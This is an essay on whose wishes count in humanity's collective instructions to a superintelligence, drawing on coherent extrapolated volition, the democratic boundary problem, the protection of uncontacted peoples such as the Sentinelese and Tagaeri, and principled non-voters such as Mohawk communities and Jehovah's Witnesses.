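# Uncontacted peoples and deliberate refusers in humanity's collective instructions to AI

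## What it means for a superintelligence to take instructions from humanity

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Even if engineers could build one and make it pursue any goal they gave it, somebody would still have to choose the goal. Under some proposals, everyone shares that choice, and the AI should do what humanity as a whole wants. The collective instructions are whatever the AI takes as humanity's joint choice, and the constituency is the set of people whose wishes go into that choice.

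Some people will give no answer when humanity is asked what a superintelligence should do. Uncontacted peoples are Indigenous groups who live without sustained direct relations with the wider world, though they usually know that outsiders exist. Nobody can ask them what an AI should do. Refusers could take part in the collective choice but decline on principle, unlike people who are indifferent or who vote no. The AI will act anyway, so its makers need a rule for both groups. Someone could answer on their behalf, their silence could block the decision, or the AI could leave them out.

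Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, gave an early statement of the difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He considered letting people vote on the principles that govern AI, and asked whether individuals or states should be represented, and how. He left the question open and warned that it might lead to a regress. He also wanted the process to include the opinions of "all who are willing to cooperate in this venture", a condition that refusers do not meet and that uncontacted peoples have had no chance to meet.

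### Asking people and predicting them

The simplest way to get collective instructions is to have people vote, answer a survey or send delegates to an assembly, and have the AI follow the result. For Gabriel, the attraction of voting is legitimacy, because people have actively endorsed the principles rather than just been given a good argument for them. Small exercises of this kind already exist, such as Collective Constitutional AI, in which the company Anthropic drew a model's written principles from public input. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the principles most participants chose would govern the model even for users who disagreed.

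The other way is to predict what people would choose. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrong and decides on box A. In a sense he still wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he knew more.

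Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to the whole species. Under CEV, the AI should do what humans would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky adds that they should have "grown up farther together", by which he means that the prediction should include how people would influence one another, rather than model each person in isolation.

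"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's predicted wishes agree. Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that the AI would stop people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but would leave pizza toppings alone, because people would go on disagreeing about them. CEV also considers how strong and clear a preference is, not just how many people hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10%.

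CEV and direct voting can be used in sequence. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure that would first find out what procedure humanity would want in its place. He expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their volitions.

A vote has no entry for a person who did not answer, whereas a prediction needs no answers and so includes uncontacted people and refusers along with everyone else, however good or bad the guess. But a prediction lacks what Gabriel valued in voting, because nobody has endorsed anything.

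### Who belongs to the constituency

Both methods need a constituency before they can start, and people cannot choose the first one by voting. If they disagree about who should vote on the AI's goals, they could hold a second vote on that question, but they would first have to decide who takes part in it. Using a third vote to decide that raises the same problem, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem.

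*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) uses Northern Ireland as an example. A referendum on its future might be held in Northern Ireland alone, across the United Kingdom, or with the Irish Republic as well. An old-style Unionist regards the United Kingdom as the proper electorate, while an Irish nationalist regards its borders as a kind of gerrymandering. Both can be sincere democrats, but more voting will not settle their disagreement because it is about who should vote.

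Work on AI faces the same circularity. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, and accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others at particular stages of its development. They want a democratic process to set those weights too, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, but somebody still has to choose the council. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) call this the bootstrapping problem in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. Any democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, and some of the people it affects, perhaps including refusers, may reasonably reject them.

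Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) replaces votes with predictions of what people would want, but its programmers must still choose whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky concedes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His programmers would start with the billions of humans now alive and use the first round of extrapolation to determine whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. That round could also exclude people. He allows that if 80% of humanity turned out selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declines to rule this out in advance because, in his view, programmers who fix the outcome have taken over the world themselves.

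Arbital starts with all living humans mainly because that is a simple boundary people can agree on without a fight. It excludes the dead and other mammals partly because they are not here to protest or withdraw their support. Uncontacted peoples will not protest about AI either, yet Arbital explicitly includes "uncontacted tribes who've never heard about AI". It gives four reasons: ignoring the powerless living seems worse than ignoring the dead, these people will be present in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The second reason seems the strongest, since the relatives of an uncontacted person are mostly uncontacted too. A comment on the page disputes weighting all living people equally. The commenter lists rival schemes, including weighting people by present influence and giving weight to everyone who has ever lived,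 and finds none so obvious that people would stop arguing.

Democratic theory has two leading answers to the boundary problem, which Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, calls the front-runners.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and to no one else. Arrhenius interprets "affects" in terms of people's interests. Under this principle, Icelanders have no say in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they do have a say in the hair spray Waco's teachers use if it destroys the ozone layer.

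The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds, and to no one else. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (2020) explains that the principle has several versions. One takes "subjected" to mean legally bound.

The political theorist F. G. Whelan concluded that democracy cannot settle its own boundaries. Arrhenius replies that the all-affected principle is already part of the democratic ideal. He accepts that no state could assemble a new electorate for each decision, but says officials can still judge institutions by how close they come to that ideal. This reply avoids an endless series of votes on who may vote, but it relies on an argument that people can reject. Sarah Song, for example, observes that such principles would include virtually everyone in the world, and argues for limiting the electorate at state borders instead. Those borders would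 be an odd limit for an AI that acts on behalf of the species.

### Being counted and being bound

Both principles tie a person's say in a decision to what the decision does to that person. In practice, a decision can harm people who had no say in it. Arrhenius imagines the United States government holding a referendum on whether to test nuclear bombs over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would hit only Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. American voters choose the border, and Mexicans suffer the fallout without having had a say.

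For any person, we can ask both whether the collective instructions count their wishes and whether the results bind them.

A superintelligence could bind people without passing laws. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed, which makes people drive slowly without commanding them to. Yudkowsky imagines that the output of CEV might be a few background rules resembling "apparent behaviors of Nature, not legal regulations". A person who has never heard of the AI could live under such rules. Even among states, the legal sense of "bind" is too narrow. Arrhenius notes that Swedish law on nuclear plants does not bind the Danes, although some of those plants stood just across the water from Copenhagen. For a superintelligence, it makes more sense to say that the results bind a person when they take effect in that person's life and the person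 has no practical way to avoid them, whether or not they agreed.

Putting the two questions side by side gives four combinations. The arrangement is a working tool and has no standing in democratic theory.

| | The results bind the person | The results do not bind the person |
|---|---|---|
| **The person's wishes count** | Ordinary membership, and also proxy counting, where someone else supplies the answer | A say over other people's lives (the American voters) |
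| **The person's wishes do not count** | Exclusion (the Mexicans) | Exemption |

A proxy is a person, an institution or a predictive model that answers for someone who gives no answer. Proxy counting is in the same cell as ordinary membership because the results still bind the absent person, whether or not the proxy answered correctly.

The lower row matters most for people who give no answer. "Leave them out of it" can mean exclusion, in which the AI ignores their wishes and changes their world anyway, or exemption, in which it ignores their wishes but leaves their world alone. A government that says it will not ask an isolated tribe to vote in a referendum has not yet said which of the two it intends.

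CEV puts all living humans in the upper left cell at the start. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that this could coerce individuals, and said he wanted minorities to have power over themselves but not over others. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure can later give each individual a separate sphere, but a procedure built from separate spheres could never turn itself back into a collective one. Under this design, the whole constituency decides whether to grant an exemption.

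### A veto is a different kind of power

The table records whether a person's wishes count, but not how much. A veto concerns how much they count, since it makes a person's objection decisive but not their approval.

Arrhenius's definition of influence makes the difference between influence and a veto precise. Let A be a proposal and B the default, which is what happens if people reach no collective decision. A person has some influence if, under at least one possible pattern of preferences among the people involved, the group chooses A if and only if that person prefers A to B. By extension, a person has a veto if their objection to A leaves the group with B under *every* pattern of the others' preferences.

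In a group of five that decides by majority, each member has influence because their vote decides the result when the other four are evenly split. If the other four all favour proposal A, the fifth member's objection changes nothing. A veto would let that member block A despite the four votes for it, but not pass A if the others opposed it. A standing veto also treats the member's silence as an objection until they agree.

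Yudkowsky's first sketch of CEV gives objections extra weight but stops short of a veto. He writes that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and that the procedure should "listen carefully for 'no'". Later in the essay he has second thoughts about fixing this rule at the start, because he fears that too much inertia would make a poor first procedure impossible to replace. Arbital adds that a small group who strongly oppose cruelty to animals should be decisive in preventing it, but this is because most people would gain little from the cruelty. Arbital also describes a case in which 90% of humanity would gain so much from owning artificial people that they override even a strong minority, whereas a person with a true veto could stop them.

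Arbital's remedy gives a true veto to the people who contributed to the AI project, but not to people who stayed silent. The contributors' own extrapolated wishes would determine whether humanity's CEV is approved or rejected as a whole, but could not be used to amend it.

### Why superintelligence makes the question harder

Democracies routinely operate with untidy boundaries, and for most decisions three things limit the damage. A superintelligence could weaken each of them.

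Most decisions are local, such as what schools in Waco teach. But Gabriel points out that advanced AI may be a global technology that nobody can easily divide up by country, much as the internet kept its basic design despite governments' efforts to shape it within their borders. If an AI's decisions alter the climate or land use everywhere, both the all-affected and the all-subjected principle would include every human in the constituency, even the most isolated.

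People can also often go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant coerces nobody as long as the customer can use another assistant or walk to the shop, but it begins to coerce when it becomes the only practical way to shop. They therefore recommend keeping several AIs with different values available. A single superintelligence acting on a single set of instructions would remove that safeguard, even for the people who have gone furthest to keep away.

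Elections recur, so a state that wrongly left people off the electoral roll can add them before the next one. Yudkowsky expects a final decision, after which the programmers set the AI "irrevocably in motion". Until then, anyone on the team can say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. CEV can rewrite itself afterwards, so an omission need not be permanent, but the rewriting depends on the wishes of those it already counts. People left out at the start would need the goodwill of the others to get in. Arbital also warns that including animals at the start might fix in place a mistake that humans would later regret. This is a weaker reason to exclude living humans, whose wishes are less likely to be alien to everyone else's.

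How much of this applies depends on the instructions. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would ask for something modest, a kind of emergency first aid, and decide the rest of its future itself. An AI with such a narrow task would constrain people much less. But the collective instructions also determine whether the task is narrow or wide, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count before anyone knows how much is at stake.

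## Uncontacted peoples: why they cannot be asked and what their isolation tells us

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) gives the most detailed worldwide count of uncontacted peoples. Survival campaigns for these peoples' right to be left alone, so it has a side in most of the arguments below. The report found credible evidence of at least 196 peoples or groups in ten countries. Brazil has 124, Peru 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13, while Venezuela, Ecuador and Paraguay have eight between them. Another four are in Indonesia, two are in West Papua, which Indonesia controls but Survival lists separately, and two are on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands. These figures add up to slightly more than 196 because some peoples move across borders and the total counts them once.

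People who hide cannot be counted in a census, so Survival required either well-tested first-hand accounts from at least two sources or evidence verified by the government concerned before adding a group to those already widely known. Much of the evidence is indirect, such as footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens and hunting traps. In 1998 Brazil recognised the Massaco territory for an uncontacted people whom no outsider had yet seen. *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above*, in Smithsonian Magazine, describes how the anthropologist Robert Walker buys commercial satellite images and estimates the size of villages by measuring their gardens and counting their huts.

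The figure of 196 mixes counts of groups with counts of whole peoples. Brazil counts every separate group, so its eight groups of uncontacted Yanomami count as eight. Venezuela may have up to five such groups, but they count as one people. The roughly 750 Mashco Piro in Peru also count as one people, though they live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Survival thinks a consistent count of groups would be higher. Its estimate in 2000 was 70, and World Rainforest Movement's *Monthly Bulletin* (2013) gave about 100. The number has risen largely because governments and neighbouring peoples now document more groups.

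The total population is even less certain. Estimates go up to 10,000 people, or about 50 per group. In *Brazil and Peru are failing uncontacted people*, Cusurichi Palacios and Marubo put the most threatened half of the groups alone at "tens of thousands of people". Those groups would need to average more than 200 members, which is hard to reconcile with Survival's account that some groups have only a few survivors and the largest has about 750. If 10,000 is right, about one human in 800,000 is uncontacted, so if an AI simply added up votes, theirs would almost never change the result.

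### What they know about outsiders

Uncontacted peoples keep away from outsiders on purpose. The UN Human Rights Council (2009) wrote in its draft guidelines that they "tend to shun any type of contact with outsiders". According to Survival, most have metal tools, which they trade for, take from neighbours or find washed up on shore. Some raid nearby villages or shout warnings from a distance. The Ayoreo of Paraguay and Bolivia, some of whom remain uncontacted, call white people *coñone*, which means "people who do things that do not make sense".

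Some groups knew what outsiders were offering and turned it down. The Tagaeri of the Ecuadorian Amazon are named after Tagae. In 1968 he and his followers refused to settle with missionaries and split off from the other Waorani families. They have since fought off many who came near, and in 1987 they speared two missionaries to death. Perhaps 20 to 30 Tagaeri survive.

The Sentinelese, who live alone on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, have responded to contact in more mixed ways. The Indian government estimates that there are about 50 of them. No outsider speaks their language or knows what they call themselves. Outsiders have been trying to contact them for at least 140 years, and from the 1960s to the late 1990s Indian officials occasionally brought gifts. The Sentinelese sometimes took the coconuts they were offered, but they regularly shot arrows at visitors who came too close.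 In 1974 one mission brought a film crew and left cloth, a doll and a pig on the shore. The islanders speared the doll and the pig and shot a film-maker in the thigh with an arrow.

Days after the 2004 tsunami, an Indian coast guard helicopter flew over North Sentinel Island and photographed a man aiming an arrow at it. In 2006 two fishermen died there after their boat drifted ashore. In 2018 the Sentinelese killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who came back after they had driven him off with arrows.

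The anthropologist Anstice Justin, who joined government visits to the island between 1986 and 2004, described a friendlier encounter in an interview with the news agency AFP, published as Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026). He said that on his first trip he waded ashore with a sack of coconuts, and the Sentinelese came out of the forest with "no sign of unfriendliness".

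### What asking would do

Visiting the Sentinelese to ask them a question, about AI or anything else, would expose them to outsiders' germs. People who have lived apart have no immunity to flu or measles, so a whole community can fall ill at once, leaving nobody to find food or nurse the sick. After outsiders reached the Nukak of Colombia in the late 1980s, disease and violence killed more than half of them. Alex Tinyú, who was a child at the time, told Survival that some of the children who lost their families starved and that jaguars ate others.

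Other peoples suffered similar or worse losses:

| People | What happened after contact |
|---|---|
| Great Andamanese, India | From nearly 7,000 in the 1850s to about 50 now |
| Panará, Brazil | More than 250 of some 350 died within twelve months |
| Suruí Paiter, Brazil | Measles and tuberculosis killed three quarters between 1980 and 1986, over a decade after first contact |
| Nambikwara, Brazil | Lost more than 90%, mostly to disease |

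Survival reports that in the Brazilian Amazon, three quarters of the peoples who survived contact lost more than 80% of their population. In its executive summary, it makes the stronger claim that disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people. The first claim is safer, because violence caused some of the deaths and a quarter of the surviving peoples lost less. But it leaves out the peoples whom contact wiped out altogether.

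Careful planning has not prevented these deaths. In 1981 Sydney Possuelo led an expedition to contact the Arara for FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency. He was determined that nobody would die, and took doctors, nurses, medicines, vehicles and a helicopter. Many of the Arara still caught diseases and died. It has not helped much when the isolated people made the first move, either. In 1973 four Cinta Larga men in Brazil followed a plane to a settlers' town. After they came home with stories about it, a party of 69 went to look, and 38 of them died of disease. The others carried the infection back to their village.

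Asking would also require prolonged contact. Somebody would first have to learn the language, which means living close to the people for months and, judging by past missions, giving them things. Brazilian specialists who met in 1987 admitted that contact missions were "introducing needs they have never had". A group that then said no would already have lost the isolation it wanted to keep. Survival therefore argues that merely seeking these peoples' consent violates their right to self-determination.

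An adult Sentinelese can reason, argue with relatives and make plans, and could presumably answer a question about the island's future if somebody put it in the right words. We cannot ask because asking would do harm. Infants, comatose patients and future people cannot be asked for different reasons. A baby has no opinion about how the world should use AI, a comatose patient cannot currently form one, and future people do not exist yet. Rules that let others decide for people who lack the capacity to decide therefore do not automatically apply to uncontacted peoples.

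These adults may not all agree about contact. Most Shompen on Great Nicobar Island reject outsiders, but some are in contact with them. The Tagaeri became a separate group because Waorani families disagreed about the missionaries. Outsiders who approach North Sentinel by boat meet whoever has come down to the beach, and cannot tell what the others think.

### From contact missions to no contact

For decades Brazilian officials tried to make contact with isolated peoples. Bina Matis, who lived through it, remembered a plane dropping machetes, axes and blankets over the village. FUNAI agents then came up the trail and left knives and pans hanging there. When the Matis went down to the agents' camp they fell ill, and many died of pneumonia. Some officials recognized the harm in making contact, including Antonio Cotrim of FUNAI, who said in 1972, "What we are really doing is a crime."

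Possuelo drew a similar conclusion from the deaths of the Arara. He pressed FUNAI to set up a department for isolated peoples and became the department's first director in 1987. From then on, FUNAI aimed to find out where these peoples lived and keep everyone else off their land. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* also attributes the change to the deaths that forced contact had caused.

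The policy restricts only outsiders. Possuelo has said that uncontacted people can still make contact if they see fit. A group in the Brazilian state of Acre did so in 2014, after cocaine traffickers attacked them. Indian officials call their similar policy for North Sentinel "eyes on, hands off". They watch the island from a distance and bar outsiders from coming within five kilometres of it.

### How isolation counts in law

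These policies began as a way to save lives. International bodies have since also based them on a people's right to run its own affairs. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) published its final guidelines, *Directrices de Protección para los Pueblos Indígenas en Aislamiento y en Contacto* (2012), after consultations in seven South American countries. In the passages that Survival quotes, the guidelines equate isolated peoples' self-determination with respect for their decision to remain isolated. They would bar outsiders and economic activity from these peoples' land, restrict access to buffer zones around it, and have states prosecute unwanted contact as a crime.

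A year later, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors human rights for the Organization of American States, published *Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation and Initial Contact in the Americas* (2013). The Commission recommended that governments recognise a right to remain in isolation, protect the land that isolation depends on, and make sure that no person or group breaks the principle of no contact.

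A court can bind states in a way that guidelines and recommendations do not. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights first ruled on isolated peoples in a case that the Commission brought against Ecuador on behalf of the Tagaeri and the neighbouring Taromenane. Survival dates the judgment to 2024. The Court published the result on 13 March 2025 in a press release, *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025).

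In 1999 Ecuador created a protected zone where nobody may ever extract oil or timber, but it did not set the boundary until 2007. The Court accepted that such a zone, with a buffer around it, can protect isolated peoples. It faulted Ecuador for the delay and for failing to keep intruders out. It also wanted a way to check whether the zone should be enlarged, because its inhabitants move around. An oil company had claimed the right to explore a field just because it lay outside the boundary, despite evidence of isolated people there, who could not lodge an objection.

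The Court held Ecuador responsible for violating many rights, including the peoples' rights to collective property, self-determination and life. It called non-contact and respect for the choice of isolation the "fundamental premises" for judging a state's actions. A state must show that it took the precautions needed to avoid contact and to stop others from undermining that choice. According to Environmental Health News' *Ecuador must expand protections for isolated Indigenous groups after court ruling*, the Court added that non-contact does not mean "abandoning this population to its fate". Three of the seven judges dissented at least in part.

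The case also involved two Taromenane sisters, aged about six and two, whom attackers abducted in 2013. Officials allowed the girls to be separated and at first left them in the care of the attackers. The Court criticised Ecuador for making decisions about the girls' lives without considering their opinions. Ecuador had a duty to listen even while respecting isolation, and once other people had forced contact on the girls, it had no reason not to ask them.

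Survival goes further, arguing that international law forbids all outside activity on isolated peoples' land because it requires their free, prior and informed consent, which nobody can get without contact. This is a campaigner's reading. The Court's press release relies on non-contact and chosen isolation and does not spell out a rule about consent. Even on Survival's reading, the missing consent concerns activity that affects these peoples' territory, so the argument does not show that they oppose everything outsiders do elsewhere.

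### What a refusal of contact covers

Survival regards the arrows from North Sentinel as a clear message to stay away. The Conversation's *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone*, written after Chau's death, disputes this, arguing that nobody should assume they know what uncontacted peoples want purely from how they treat trespassers, and that only communication could settle this. The Sentinelese accepted gifts from visitors for years, and India ended the visits because of the risk of an epidemic. The article also doubts that "choice" is the right word for a society that may not think in such individual terms.

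World Rainforest Movement asked in 2013 whether isolation is a voluntary choice or a survival strategy. For many groups it must be partly a survival strategy. Joro Picanerai, an Ayoreo woman, spent her childhood running from ranchers' bulldozers until her group had to leave the forest in 2004. People in that position are certainly avoiding ranchers, but their isolation doesn't show whether they object to everyone else. Experience in Brazil suggests that some isolated peoples would like to trade and have friends outside, but stay away for fear of conflict or exploitation.

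Still, a refusal made out of fear is a refusal. If a patient turns down an operation because anaesthetics frighten her, the surgeon may not operate, even if her reason seems weak. People can also take coconuts and still shoot at visitors who come too close, because they can want the coconuts without wanting the visitors. When a group has driven people off for decades, the reasonable conclusion is that it does not want outsiders to come, at least not the kind it knows about.

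The isolation of uncontacted peoples is much weaker evidence of their views on AI than of their wish to avoid contact. It is fair to guess that they would not want AI projects to intrude on their land, but we can't infer from their isolation what they would think of AI elsewhere.

Whether these peoples' refusal of contact applies to an instruction humanity might give a superintelligence depends on the instruction. It plainly applies to mining the forest on Great Nicobar or landing machines on North Sentinel. The Sentinelese have expressed no view on reorganising hospitals in Lagos, and they have almost nothing at stake in it. Controlling the climate is the difficult case, because it would change the rain on the island and the sea around it without anybody setting foot there. The islanders might be grateful to whoever stopped the sea from rising, or appalled that strangers had interfered with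 it, and an arrow fired at a helicopter is not evidence for either.

### The case for planned contact

Some anthropologists think that leaving isolated peoples alone will kill them. *Protecting isolated tribes* (Walker and Hill, 2015), an editorial in the journal *Science*, urged South American governments to make controlled contact with them. Robert Walker studies villages by satellite, and Kim Hill had worked with isolated tribes for nearly 30 years. They argued that these groups are not really isolated, because they keep meeting loggers, miners and neighbours, who bring disease to places where there is no doctor. A government that made contact deliberately could provide food and round-the-clock medical care for as long as people needed it. Walker and Hill called controlled contact "the only possible strategy for protecting these people", and claimed that it could be "quite safe" if well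 designed.

Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone* sets out the assumptions behind this proposal. One is that populations this small cannot last, for genetic, immunological and political reasons. Walker told VICE News, "People are going extinct while the world watches." Another assumption is that isolated people would eagerly accept contact once they had full information and realised that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them.

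Survival International (2015) replied that the contacts Walker and Hill cited as safe had been catastrophic and had killed many people. FUNAI rejected the proposal the following year in an open letter signed by 18 experts, which Jo Griffin reported on for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The journalist David Hill (2015), who is not the Hill who co-wrote the editorial, objected in *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions* that planned contact would violate these peoples' rights as well as endanger their lives.

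The critics have the better evidence on the medical question. Possuelo's expedition to the Arara was close to what Walker and Hill recommend, and it failed, though they could reply that it had a few doctors rather than years of continuous care. The long-run evidence is more mixed. The Matis fell to 87 people after contact and now number around 500, so contact does not always end in extinction. But government research in Peru found that Indigenous populations take about 150 years on average to stabilise after contact.

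Survival itself gives some support to Walker and Hill's starting point. It warns that nearly half of all uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years, and that at least 36 of Brazil's groups live on land with no legal protection. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said he lacked the information to endorse the ten-year figure but agreed that the danger was growing.

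Both sides believe that many of these peoples are in serious trouble, but they disagree about whether governments can keep intruders out. Survival says that uncontacted peoples thrive where outsiders stay away. Walker and Hill think governments will fail to keep outsiders away, because companies lobby for access to the land and drug traffickers ignore the rules. If they are right, a policy of leaving these peoples alone would leave them exposed to traffickers. But a government too weak to guard a border might also struggle to pay for the decades of medical care in the forest that Walker and Hill's plan depends on.

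In May 2026, Justin made the more modest proposal of holding tightly regulated meetings with the Sentinelese, so that somebody could at least tell them, "there are other people who are trying to disturb you." He thinks India's policy is well-intentioned, but that outsiders are closing in on North Sentinel anyway. Police arrested two fishermen in the surrounding waters in February. The year before, they caught an American who had landed for five minutes with a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, hoping to become a YouTube star.

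This comes closer to consulting people than Walker and Hill's plan does, since its purpose is to inform the Sentinelese, not to bring them into Indian society. It still carries the medical risk, and with about 50 people on the island, a single epidemic could kill them all. Because nobody can speak to them, delivering that one sentence would take many visits, each of which might bring in an infection. Survival responds that the Sentinelese have already made their wishes clear.

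### If contact became safe

None of these people were writing about superintelligence, and the rest of this argument is conjecture. Suppose a superintelligence could make contact medically safe, perhaps by sending sterile machines instead of people or by inventing protection against every common infection. Suppose it could also learn Sentinelese from recordings made at a distance and speak it well at the first meeting. Under those conditions, the Arara need not have died, and Justin's warning would take an afternoon to convey.

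The strongest practical reason for not asking would then be gone, but the reason based on self-determination would remain. As far as anyone can tell, the Sentinelese do not want strangers on their beach. Even a germ-free machine that spoke perfect Sentinelese would go against that apparent wish if it came ashore to ask whether they would like a say in the future of AI. With a superintelligence available, it would be more accurate to say that these people have declined to be asked than to say, as we do now, that they cannot be asked.

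People often decline questions they have never heard. A householder who puts up a sign turning away salespeople doesn't know what the next caller is selling, but she has declined to hear about it. She has not said whether she would buy it. Similarly, if the Sentinelese have declined to be asked about AI, they have not voted for or against anything, and their refusal does not entitle anyone to make up a vote for them.

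A better objection is that the refusal depends on facts that the superintelligence would change. If people hide because outsiders bring guns and disease, they might welcome an outsider who brought neither. Walker and Hill expected this, and they may be right about some groups. But a group can learn that contact has become safe only by being contacted. An AI that went ahead would be gambling that people would later approve of an approach they had refused.

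Possuelo's rule avoids the gamble. Outsiders stay away, and the people inside come out if and when they wish. A superintelligence could follow this rule far better than FUNAI could. It could keep loggers off the land, and if a group came to look around a town, as the Cinta Larga's party of 69 did, it could make sure they all got home alive. But it would have to be strict about what counts as staying away. The Matis were free to ignore the knives and pans FUNAI left on their trail, but leaving them was still part of a contact mission. The same would be true of an AI that left tempting presents at the edge of the forest.

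The evidence that a people has declined contact is also stronger for some of the 196 than for others. The Sentinelese have repeatedly driven visitors away, and the Tagaeri turned down a specific offer. Outsiders know other groups only from footprints and empty shelters, and may never have approached them. Salomon Dunu, a Matsés man from Peru whose own people once lived without contact, says that his uncontacted neighbours cover their tracks with leaves and sticks when they hear someone coming. This shows that they do not want to be found by whoever is coming, and in that part of the forest those people have often carried guns or chainsaws.

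## People who refuse to take part on principle

A refuser, in the sense used here, could take part in a collective choice about AI but declines on principle. The Sentinelese are not refusers in this sense, because nobody has offered them a part in such a choice. Some anthropologists would still call them refusers. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's essay *Refusal* argues for calling them "voluntarily isolated", because "uncontacted" implies that they don't know what they are doing when they drive visitors away.

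### Refusal, apathy, opposition and boycott

An indifferent person would not much mind if a neighbour filled in her ballot for her, but a refuser would. Someone who votes no takes part in the process and hopes for a different result. A tactical boycotter stays away to change the result or win better terms, and will vote next time if voting looks more useful.

A person refuses the collective instructions only if she objects to helping choose them, to the question itself, or to the questioner's claim to speak for her. Many people who dislike AI are therefore not refusers. Someone who signs a petition to ban superintelligence has in effect voted no, and someone who never uses a chatbot may just have no use for one.

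Most residents of Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk reserve of about 10,000 people across the river from Montreal, choose not to vote in Canadian elections. Before the 2025 federal election, the local newspaper predicted a boycott. Taiaiake Alfred, a specialist in Mohawk politics who also abstains, thought "boycott" was not quite the right word. In La Converse's *Don’t vote, it’s not your government* (2025), he explained that he bore Canada no hostility, but that "my political community is not Canada", so he had no civic duty to vote there.

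Alfred had practical reasons too. Kahnawà:ke makes up only about 9% of its electoral district's population, so he thought voting would surrender Mohawk nationhood and gain nothing in return. But he could see a case for everyone voting if a far-right candidate were running and Mohawk votes could keep him out. His refusal is therefore not absolute, but it is still principled, since he would need a serious reason to set it aside.

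Turnout figures do not distinguish people like Alfred from other people who did not vote. Passafiume (2026), in *Elections Canada says 40% of people in Indigenous communities voted federally*, reports that just over 40% of registered electors in Indigenous communities voted in 2025, against nearly 70% across Canada. In Quebec's Indigenous communities, only 21.1% did. Some nonvoters regard voting as a breach of their treaties with the Crown. But according to FIPA's *Elections Canada says 40 of people in Indigenous communities voted federally*, some people in Nunavik wanted to vote and found their polling station had closed early for lack of staff. Communities are also divided. La Converse's *Honouring tradition and sovereignty* found that many people in Kanehsatà:ke, another Mohawk community near Montreal, do not vote and a few do.

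Sacrifices are better evidence of principle than whether people voted, because nobody makes them out of apathy. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the Iroquois national lacrosse team missed the 2010 world championship in Britain because its players would not travel on American or Canadian passports.

### The act, the question and the authority

A refuser may object to the act of voting, to the question on the ballot, or to the authority that is asking. One way to tell which is to ask what would have to change before that person took part.

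Some anarchists object to voting itself, so a better question or a better government would not change their minds. In *Nonvoting*, Watner argues that voting is implicitly coercive because it supports a government that people cannot opt out of. He adds that a majority cannot vote away one person's rights, just as it cannot make two plus two equal five. He also thinks that turnout makes governments look legitimate, because voters appear to approve of whoever rules them. The Anarchist Library's *Why You Shouldn't Vote* argues similarly that voting makes government seem to come from the people, who never asked for it, but notes that not all anarchists accept these arguments. The nineteenth-century anarchist Lysander Spooner, quoted by Mises Wire, held that voting pledges a person to the constitution only if it is perfectly voluntary.

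Jehovah's Witnesses have no quarrel with voting as such. The Watchtower's *Questions From Readers* (1999) explains that their congregations often settle meeting times and the use of funds by a show of hands. What they avoid is political elections, for which the magazine gives five reasons:

- Jesus described his followers as "no part of the world".
- Witnesses see themselves as ambassadors of God's Kingdom, and ambassadors stay out of their host country's affairs.
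- People who vote someone into office may share responsibility for what he does there.
- Politics would divide the congregation.
- Neutrality lets Witnesses preach to people of every party.

Whether Jehovah's Witnesses refuse to take part depends on the question. They would probably refuse to join a worldwide vote on what a superintelligence should do. The Christian Post's *Jehovah’s Witnesses Opt Not to Vote* repeats their American spokesman's remark to a newspaper that voting on a political "issue" would be as much of a problem as voting for a candidate. But they do not refuse to obey the winner. New Lines Magazine's *Why Some People of Faith Refrain From Voting in the US* says they believe God's kingdom is the only legitimate government, yet the Watchtower tells them to respect and cooperate with elected officials. Where the law makes voting compulsory, a Witness may go to the polling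 booth, and what he does inside is between him and God.

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are a confederacy of six nations that includes the Mohawk and the Onondaga. Many of them reject the authority of whoever is asking them to take part. They govern themselves, and their 50 chiefs reach decisions by consensus. The treaty they cite most often, the Two Row Wampum, describes the Haudenosaunee and the settlers travelling side by side without interfering with each other. Kevin Deer, an elder in Kahnawà:ke, calls Canadian elections the settlers' "internal business", which implies that a Mohawk who voted in one would be interfering in another country's affairs.

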